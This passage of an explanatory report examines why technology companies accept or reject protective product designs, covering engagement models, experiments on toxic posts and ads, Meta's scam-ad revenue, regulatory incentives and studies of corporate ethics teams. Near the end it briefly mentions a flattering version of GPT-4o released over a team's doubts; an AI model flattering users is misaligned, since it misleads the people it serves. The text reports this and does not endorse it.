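
Companies often fight such laws, though, perhaps because the design would still lose them money. If the long-run gains in the example were $20 million instead of $50 million, each company would lose $20 million even with every rival under the same rule, so competition would be only part of the problem.

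It is also unclear how many users a company would lose. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) studied 1,810 American Facebook users who had installed a browser extension. For one group, the extension replaced personalised ads with ads that Facebook had chosen for other people. In the long run, this group spent 13% less time on Facebook, but the researchers found little evidence that people moved to competitors such as X and Reddit. People who find an app less absorbing may do something else instead of switching to a competitor. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, so it would have missed anyone who switched to TikTok on their phone.

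### Rewarding only what a company can measure

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of employees who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure well. If the tasks compete for the employee's time, a bigger reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others.

Suppose a product manager can divide her 40-hour week between increasing engagement and helping teenagers sleep. Each hour on engagement adds $50 to her expected bonus. Nobody measures how well teenagers sleep, so an hour on that adds nothing. If she finds both equally pleasant, she will spend all 40 hours on engagement, and she would do the same if the bonus were $5 an hour. On a fixed salary, she would have no reason to refuse if her employer asked her to spend ten hours helping teenagers sleep.

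Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who values two tasks may do best to pay a fixed salary, even when one of them is easy to measure, because a bonus for that task can draw effort away from the other. This can happen even when employees care about teenagers, if acting on that concern costs them money. Some people will accept that loss, as Instagram's researchers arguably did when they kept recommending private accounts, but a company can't count on it.

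### When clicks differ from considered wishes

Even a company with no interest in profit could misjudge what its users want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. When a guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, the host kindly refills it, though the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

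In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. She looks at one item after another, and her thoughtful side enjoys them until it has had enough. If the last item appealed to her impulsive side, though, she goes on to the next one anyway. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item she wants.
- *W* is the value of what she could be doing instead.
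- *q* is the chance, after each item, that her thoughtful side still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks her impulsive side, which the researchers call "moreishness".

Her average session length and her net benefit from a visit are then

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In each formula, the first part covers the items she wants and the second part covers those she watches only because she is hooked. If the net benefit would be negative, she stays away. The table shows the results for *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, so she wants ten items on an average visit.

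| Moreishness (*p*) | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | – | 0 | 0 |

As the content becomes more moreish, the user's engagement nearly doubles while her benefit almost disappears, and then she quits. A company that tracked only engagement would see steady success followed by a sudden loss it couldn't explain.

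The company could also lengthen her visits by improving the content. If *q* rises to 0.95 and nothing hooks her, she looks at 20 items and gets a net benefit of 20. She also looks at 20 items if *q* stays at 0.9 and *p* rises to about 0.91, but her net benefit is zero. An A/B test that measures session length would give both changes the same score.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of other data could help a company tell these cases apart. Surveys that ask whether a post was worth someone's time are an obvious source. The simplified model assumes that users can judge in advance whether a visit will be worth it, which people with a strong habit often can't do. Real users also have different limits, so a company would probably lose them gradually, and a two-week test would miss most of the loss.

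### Products that people use but wish did not exist

Some people keep using an app because their friends are on it, even though it makes them worse off. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Product market traps in social media* by asking more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need, or would pay, for various four-week breaks from TikTok and Instagram. Some of the offers were real, so the students had a reason to answer honestly. The table gives the average answers from each app's users.

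| Four-week break | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student stops alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| Other participants on campus get the same request | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participants on campus stop | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit the app alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit together. Among users who preferred a world without the app, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. By comparison, only 5% preferred a world without a maps app.

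The two ways of asking sometimes gave different results. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having the app on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram the figures were 46% and 57%. Students also aren't typical users, and some of the researchers founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks from social media. Even so, the gap between leaving alone and leaving together is large, especially for TikTok.

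This result weakens the hope that unhappy users will punish a company by leaving. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, fear of missing out makes time away from the app less pleasant, which lowers *W*. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.5 in the example above, the user will put up with 30 unwanted items per visit instead of 10 before she quits. The company then has less to gain from treating her better.

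A company can profit from making life worse for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that people without an account can't see comments on TikTok videos or full threads on X. They suggest that regulators look closely at features like these and at the default number and type of notifications.

### What toxic posts are worth

The models don't show how much money a protective design would cost. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, tested one such design without the companies' help. A browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. According to ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), 742 people took part, and posts counted as toxic if they were rude, disrespectful or hostile.

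People who saw fewer toxic posts also saw fewer ads and spent less time on the platforms. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic posts make people curious. A company that relies on ads can therefore expect to lose revenue if it hides such posts, at least for the first six weeks.

The loss might be smaller if a company hid toxic posts itself, because it could choose good replacements for them. Participants in the experiment also wrote less toxic posts. A few hundred people were too few to improve anyone else's feed much this way, but the effect might be larger if everyone had the feature.

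An experiment on the social network Bluesky was more encouraging. Researchers assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks. One feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. Northwestern University (2026) reports that this feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. The earlier experiment's loss of engagement is compatible with this result, since people can enjoy a feed just as much and still spend less time on it.

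### How Google made money from fewer ads

Google found a case where restraint paid for itself. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how people learn to ignore ads on the search page if the ads are poor, and to give them more attention if they are good.

An ordinary A/B test mixes this learning with the immediate effect of changing the page. Google's researchers separated them by showing two groups different ads for about three months, then giving both groups the same page. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had learned.

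An invented example shows how this can reverse a decision. With four ads on a page and a 2% chance of a click on each, 100 searches produce eight clicks. Google removes the two worst ads, and the chance of a click on each remaining ad rises to 3%. The same number of searches now produces six clicks, a quarter fewer, and Google would drop the idea after a short test. Over the following months, people notice that the ads have become more useful, and the chance rises to 4.2%, which brings the total to 8.4 clicks.

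Google cut the number of search ads on smartphones by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. They work in Google's search advertising group and give no revenue figures, but the company had little reason to keep cutting ads for two years if the cuts were losing money.

The same approach might not work on social media. In another part of the 2026 Facebook experiment, the extension hid 82% of ads. Active time rose by only 6%, and the effect on engagement was still small after 19 weeks. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues add that a nine-year experiment at Facebook found a similarly weak response. If halving the ads raised time by about 4%, Facebook would still lose nearly half its ad revenue at current prices. The comparison is imperfect because Google measured attention to ads, while the Facebook studies mainly measured time.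 People might also click more on Facebook's ads if there were fewer of them. But people probably want ads less when they're looking at a cousin's wedding photos than when they're searching for a plumber.

### Meta's scam ads

Meta's documents contain estimates for most of the terms in the condition. The protective design here is advertiser verification, which requires advertisers to prove who they are before their ads run. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the 2025 Reuters articles describing the documents.

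In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Its spokesman Andy Stone called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower. Ads with clear signs of fraud, a narrower category, brought in about $7 billion a year.

Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. According to a document from November 2024, it earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that carried a higher legal risk, and this revenue almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads." At that rate, Meta would earn back a $1 billion fine in about 52 days, so even a certain fine would not have made removing the ads profitable. According to the same document, Meta's leaders decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

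According to a document from February 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million, in the first half of that year. That is less than 4% of the $3.5 billion. Revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake also counted toward the limit.

Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, but the manager's message suggests that staff had to treat it as one. Meta also planned to cut scams and other prohibited ads from 10.1% of revenue to 7.3% by the end of 2025. A company-wide limit of 0.15% would have made that impossible unless other ads replaced the lost ones. The limit may have applied only to one team's work for six months. Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

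In the second half of 2024, a special team enforcing Meta's rules on ads from China cut scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against such ads worldwide.

Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion to set up and up to 4.8% of revenue, which would have been as much as $7.9 billion in 2024. Google, which also earns most of its revenue from advertising, says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta's staff prepared to announce universal verification in 2025, but its leaders cancelled the plan for reasons that aren't in the documents.

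### How Taiwan changed the sum

In 2024 Taiwan required large platforms to verify all advertisers and threatened Meta with a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta had been earning about $342 million a year there from ads that broke its rules, and fines for 1,900 ads would have equaled that revenue. Meta rushed to comply after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying.

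Taiwan collected only about $590,000 in fines from Meta in 2025, for four violations. The threat of fines worked because they applied to each ad and officials could easily check whether Meta had verified the advertiser. Taiwan's government says that investment scam ads fell by 96%, although it credits several measures, including its own ad-scanning software. In Meta's tests, which also covered Singapore, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29%.

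But Meta recovered much of the lost revenue by showing the blocked ads more often in other countries. Its staff recognised that this moved the harm there too. A rule in one market can protect people there partly by shifting harm to people elsewhere, and it costs the company less than it appears to.

Expected penalties elsewhere have grown since Meta made its estimates. On 3 December 2026 the EU accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam ads, according to *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* (Digital Journal, 2026). In these preliminary findings, the EU called for better advertiser verification and easier reporting, according to *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Abdullahi, 2026). *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (Markovic, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 6% of turnover. On Meta's 2024 revenue that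 would be $9.9 billion, about ten times what the company had expected to pay.

In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads, according to its Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). Such suits may fail. Meta argues that Section 230 protects it, and a federal judge in California called its arguments for dismissing a similar case "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

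Meta now seems to be moving towards verifying its advertisers, with a target of 90%. Sezen Yeşil, one of its policy directors, said in November 2026 that it had verified half of them, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026).

### Which incentives change which term

People who want companies to protect users have proposed many incentives. The table shows how seven of them would affect the condition.

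| Incentive | Effect on the condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Raises expected penalties | Strong in Taiwan |
| Common rules | Reduce the loss of users to rivals | Indirect |
| Subscriptions | Reduce the revenue lost when people use the product less | Simulations |
| Longer tests | Reveal long-run gains that short tests miss | Good for some designs |
| Executive pay | Gives managers a reason to count those gains | Very little |
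| Investor pressure | Adds a cost to refusing | One suggestive case |
| Easier switching | Raises long-run gains, but may also raise losses to rivals | No direct test |

**Liability** influences a company's decisions through the chance of a penalty as much as through its size. *Meta's ad revenue gains 26%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta took a $9.89 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026 for its settlement over teenagers. That is about 15% of the quarter's revenue. But Meta owes this money whatever it designs next, because the charge is for past conduct. It will change future decisions only if managers now think another penalty is more likely, or if breaking the settlement's terms would cost them more.

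Delay also makes penalties cheaper, because a company can use the money during years of appeals, though interest can offset this. According to Rijo, the $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge set in October carries 15% annual interest, so an unsuccessful appeal would add $3.75 billion for each year it lasted.

**Common rules** can change a company's incentives without requiring a particular design. Bursztyn and colleagues discuss a tax on social media use. It would reduce what a company earns from each extra hour of use, and therefore what it loses by giving that hour up. They estimate that a tax high enough to stop all use would have left the students in their experiment better off on average, though they don't recommend going that far. A smaller tax would help people who don't use the apps but could hurt people who enjoy them.

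**Subscriptions** look less promising than their supporters hope. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used their Facebook results to simulate a version of the site that charged a fee and showed no ads. It made no more profit than the version with ads, and users were worse off because they dislike paying much more than they dislike ads. When the simulation offered both versions, about 17% of users paid. Facebook therefore has little reason to switch voluntarily. However, the simulations held the quality of posts constant, so they can't show whether a company funded by subscriptions would promote fewer toxic posts. Subscriptions can also tempt companies to mistreat customers, as the case of Amazon Prime shows.

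**Longer tests** are the cheapest of these changes, and they don't require a law or a new business model. Facebook had to track results for a year to learn that sending fewer notifications benefited the company. Longer tests support restraint only when it does eventually benefit the company.

**Executive pay** is the remedy that follows most directly from Holmström and Milgrom's model, but the model also shows why it is difficult. Facebook told employees in 2019 that their bonuses would depend partly on progress on major social issues. In 2020 Instagram still rejected making accounts private by default because it forecast a loss of teenage users. One case proves little, but progress on social issues is harder to measure than a 2.2% fall in daily users. A bonus tied to something countable, such as the number of teenagers who receive messages from adult strangers, might work better. Managers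 would then have a reason to make that number look good, so someone outside the company should do the counting.

Investor pressure may have helped bring about Apple's Screen Time. In January 2018, the investment firm Jana Partners and California's teachers' pension fund, which together owned about $2 billion of Apple shares, asked the company to give parents better tools for limiting children's phone use. Apple replied that month that new controls were already on the way and announced Screen Time in June, so the letter may have changed little. Agreeing also cost Apple little because its main business is selling devices. At Meta, dissatisfied investors can sell their shares but can't outvote Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes.

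**Easier switching** would let people leave an app without losing touch with their friends. The ACCESS Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require communication services to work with one another, so that someone could quit Instagram and still message people who use it. Earlier versions failed, and this one was still in committee in June 2026. If fear of missing out keeps people on an app, such a requirement could make companies work harder to please them. But it would also make it easier for a teenager who has reached her time limit on one app to continue the same conversation on another with no limit. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that having more separate platforms would by itself free people from the trap.

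## How companies are organised, and why guidelines seldom decide

A possible fine or a long-run gain affects a product only if someone raises it before launch and the people in charge listen. Many technology companies have written ethical principles to encourage this, and some have hired staff to apply them. There is little evidence that the principles alone change what developers decide. Ethics staff have changed some products, but usually with the help of a law, press coverage or an argument that the change would be good for business.

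### Testing a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 short dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. In one, a developer could either copy company data to a personal hard drive to work on at home or stay late at the office. Participants chose one of the two actions or said they were unsure.

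About half of the students and professionals read that the ACM code was the backbone of their imaginary employer's culture, and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. In the dilemma about the hard drive, 84% of the professionals who saw the code chose to stay late, as did 84% of those who didn't see it.

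Another dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less when it detected an emissions test. Judging by the published counts, 43% of the professionals who saw the code of ethics would have written such software, compared with 38% of those who didn't. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The experiment had about 50 professionals in each group, so it was likely to detect only a large effect, a difference of roughly 27 percentage points between the groups. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, which may have narrowed the difference. And participants only said what they would do, without pressure from a manager.

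Research in other fields is more encouraging. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code of ethics, and two that found no significant effect. However, *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several studies as evidence that guidelines alone don't change professionals' decisions. Nobody seems to have repeated the ACM experiment with a larger group of developers.

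News stories may work better than codes of ethics. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them would have written the cheating software. But students who follow the news may be more careful anyway.

A later experiment measured people's work instead of their intentions. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 engineers, most of them on a university machine-learning course, to write software that predicted people's maths scores from job applications. A reminder about bias made the predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Some engineers also received a plain guide to correcting bias. Those who understood it reduced bias, but most didn't follow it.

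Better data helped most, and a third of its benefit came from engineers working harder when they had it. Companies that want fairer products may therefore gain more by paying for good data than by circulating advice.

Designers of privacy features can get more specific help than a general code. For *Privacy Starts with UI*, Maloku, Klymenko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 102 earlier works, interviewed 15 people who design or build interfaces, and produced a catalogue of eight privacy patterns. They then tested it with 11 people in workshops and a survey. This test can show whether designers find the catalogue useful, but not whether their employers would launch its designs.

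Some decisions are also outside a developer's control. According to an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, codes for engineers are limited because whether to build a product at all is a matter of business ethics. At Instagram, executives decided what to do about like counts, and a developer who knew the ACM code perfectly could not have changed the default.

### Launch dates, metrics and reorganisations

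Ethics staff are supposed to have more influence than written guidelines. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. The interviewees generally found product teams friendly, but product managers controlled the time and money, and senior leaders set the launch dates.

Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after they had trained a model, when a serious correction would delay the launch. Sam, who had worked at a large company, said that nobody was hostile but teams would tell her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Several people had better experiences when they joined a project at the start, because the team could still act on their suggestions without much extra work.

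Ethical benefits were also hard to measure. James, a doctoral student, had interned at a company whose business depended on engagement. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong. Supporters of the hypothetical pause screen would have the same difficulty.

Numerical measures could also create problems. When ethics staff gave engineers tools for comparing how well a model worked for different groups of people, the engineers asked what score they needed to pass, such as 80% or 85%. Often neither the law nor the research set a passing score.

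Frequent reorganisations made all this worse. James had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects people had already tried. Staff without formal authority depend on knowing whom to persuade, so they lose much of their influence when those people move to another team.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports similar problems from interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven of the 26 did their ethics work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Organisations most commonly acted only after bad press or under legal pressure.

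In the same interviews, people described structures that they thought helped. A few organisations reviewed products for possible harm before release, counted ethics work as part of someone's job, and had a regular way to take a dispute to senior management. Some placed specialists inside product groups. The researchers did not compare the products of companies with and without such structures.

At a workshop where Rakova and colleagues presented their early results, several groups wanted employees and oversight committees to have a veto that nobody could overrule. Such a veto would have settled many of the disputes at Meta in the researchers' favour, but it would also let one overcautious committee block a useful product, with no one to correct the mistake. A veto that the chief executive could overrule only by giving written reasons would be a sensible compromise, and those reasons would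 be useful to a regulator later.

### The gap between policy and practice

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations adopt formal policies to appear legitimate while daily work goes on much as before. They called this decoupling. A school principal, for example, can announce a new teaching policy but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

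Later researchers added a second kind of decoupling, in which people carry out the policy but it does little to achieve its stated purpose. Both kinds occur in large companies' protective features. Instagram said adults could not message teenagers who didn't follow them, but many such messages still got through. TikTok did show teenagers its 60-minute prompt, but it barely reduced their use. The second kind is harder to criticise in public, because the company has done what it announced.

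Product teams can launch without consulting ethics staff even when nobody is lying. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large company who said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He explained that small teams couldn't check every product, and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He said he had never noticed an ethical problem around a launch, because the company was well managed and such issues "rarely surface". Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racially biased algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a team for responsible AI at their company. The sample is tiny, but product managers are the people ethics staff most need to reach.

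Formal procedures don't necessarily ensure that ethical concerns affect product decisions. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies, half of them at social media companies. One worked at a company with clear guidelines and release reviews, but on joining a major project to reduce its risks, was told to do what was possible in the three months before launch: "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

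Another ethics team got a fairness measure added to its company's A/B testing system so that colleagues could see it beside their business results, but no one had to act on it. Such a measure becomes a guardrail metric only when a bad result can stop a launch.

Some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed accepted this arrangement. They thought their job was to provide information, and that product managers were better placed to weigh it against cost and usefulness. This view has some merit, because an ethics specialist may not know what users would lose if a feature were removed, but the product manager usually also has a launch date to meet.

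### How staff win changes

Ethics staff in *Minimum Viable Ethics* had more influence when they argued that the law required a change, or that the change would improve the product or help in a crisis. The legal argument was the most effective. One person said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement overrides any amount of disagreement from executives. Some companies had set up well-funded teams to document their models or deliver ads more fairly because existing or expected laws required it.

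Companies are less likely to follow a lawyer's recommendation than a legal requirement. In 2020 Instagram refused to make teenagers' accounts private by default, although its legal team supported the change. It introduced a partial version the next year, around the deadline for Britain's Children's Code.

Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, asked 16 people at 13 companies what had persuaded their employers to do more about responsible AI. All 16 mentioned fear of bad press. Several kept lists of other companies' public failures to bring up in meetings. When competitors cut their ethics teams, some staff argued that their own company could stand out by keeping its team.

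A participant at a social media company negotiated launch delays of a fixed number of weeks, during which the product team would work on the problem. Teams accepted this because they knew when the delay would end. The weakness is that the product launches on the agreed date even if the problem remains.

Others made ethical changes easier to make. One got a change made while engineers were already moving a system to new hardware. Another offered less paperwork to teams that cooperated, and told colleagues who wanted more data that users would share more if the product were explained better. This probably worked, but users may not be better off if greater openness leads the company to collect more of their personal information.

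Staff and press attention worked together at Twitter. In 2020 users complained that its photo-cropping software seemed to favour white faces. Twitter's machine-learning ethics team tested the software and found that it departed from equal treatment by 4% in favour of white people and by 8% in favour of women. In May 2021 the company began showing most photos uncropped on phones. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the researchers who had interviewed ethics staff in 2019, led the team by then. She concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures.

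The team had a public complaint, a measurable fault and a cheap remedy. Few of the disputed designs at Meta had all three. A product manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that it was virtually impossible to launch a fairness improvement that did much damage to a product's results without a near-term legal risk. That rule would almost automatically exclude an effective time limit.

Even successful arguments can have unwelcome effects. One interviewee's team worked on explaining its company's systems to users until managers moved the team to legal compliance. The interviewee felt that the work now served the company more than its users. A participant in the study by Wang and colleagues said their company was too afraid of criticism to do any ethics work that outsiders might notice.

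Companies also feared weak lawsuits, because a court can make them hand over embarrassing documents. This fear may lead a company to fix a problem, but it could equally lead managers to stop asking researchers to look for problems.

### Who did not take part

The accounts of refusals in these interviews come mainly from the people who were refused. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. People with the worst experiences may have been either the most willing or the most afraid to talk. Ahlawat and colleagues did not seek out legal or policy teams, although these turned out to have some of the strongest influence over products.

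Very few participants in any of the studies had the power to approve a launch. Wang and colleagues came closest, with four managers or executives among their 16 participants, but only one of the 16 worked at a social media company. Most interviewees in all four studies dealt with bias in AI, not with time limits or private accounts.

Still, the internal documents from Meta and TikTok describe similar obstacles, and their writers were not answering a researcher's questions. Because the two kinds of evidence agree, it is unlikely that disappointed staff invented the pattern.

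### What became of the dedicated teams

Several people interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* lost their jobs before or after speaking to the researchers. The largest companies have closed or moved whole teams.

| Team | What happened | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Civic Integrity | Split up in December 2020 | Its methods could now help with other topics, such as health |
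| Meta, Responsible Innovation | Closed in September 2022 | Most members would do similar work elsewhere in the company |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Cut to about seven people in October 2022 and closed in March 2023 | More of the work would happen in product teams |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Split up in November 2023, with most members joining the generative AI group | Staff would be closer to the development of products |
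| OpenAI, Superalignment | Closed in May 2024 | The work would continue across its research teams |
| OpenAI, Model Behavior | Joined a larger research group in September 2025 | It would be closer to the development of models |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Closed in February 2026 | A routine reorganisation |

Civic Integrity and Model Behavior worked directly on what users saw, while Superalignment studied how to control future AI systems much more capable than people. Superalignment's closure is therefore weak evidence about features such as break reminders. Its co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

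Microsoft's team had about 30 members in 2020. Platformer reported that the team later warned that the company's new image generator could harm artists by copying their styles, and proposed blocking requests that named living artists. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without adopting this proposal. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the concerns. Neither account gives enough detail to judge how much protection was lost.

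When Microsoft cut the team in 2022, an executive told its members that the work was not going away but "evolving" towards the product teams. Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI, and in 2024 it reported that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, over half of them full time. The closure therefore does not prove that the company had given up on ethics. But former members said that their job had been to show designers how to apply the company's general principles, and that the central office did not do this as well.

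The case for moving ethics staff into product teams is fairly strong. Embedded staff learn about a project early, when changes are easier to make, and they don't need an invitation. The interviews support both points. But someone who wants to delay a launch may then have to persuade a boss whose success depends on that launch. An independent team can object more freely but may hear about the product too late. No study seems to have compared a company's products before and after such a move, so the companies' explanation remains untested.

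OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which had about 14 members, illustrates the trade-off. A few months after the company overruled the team's doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o, the team moved into the group that trains the models. Its members can now try to prevent flattery instead of objecting to it just before launch, but they also work for the people whose model they might want to stop.

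A company can protect the power to stop a launch by giving it to people outside the product organisation. In September 2024, OpenAI said a safety committee of its board could delay the release of a major model until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee has formal authority, but it can use it only if staff report a problem in time and it considers the problem serious enough.

Meta has moved towards less human review. A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission requires it to review products for privacy risks, and for years its employees examined new features before launch. In May 2025, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated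 ones. But internal documents showed it was also considering automating assessments of risks to young users.

In October 2025, Meta laid off more than 100 people from its risk review organisation. Many product changes are too trivial to need an expert, and automating their review could free the remaining staff for the hardest cases. But the automated reviews rely on a product team's description of its own feature, and the team wants permission to launch. In 2020, for example, Instagram's growth team would probably have described public accounts for teenagers as a way to make friends.
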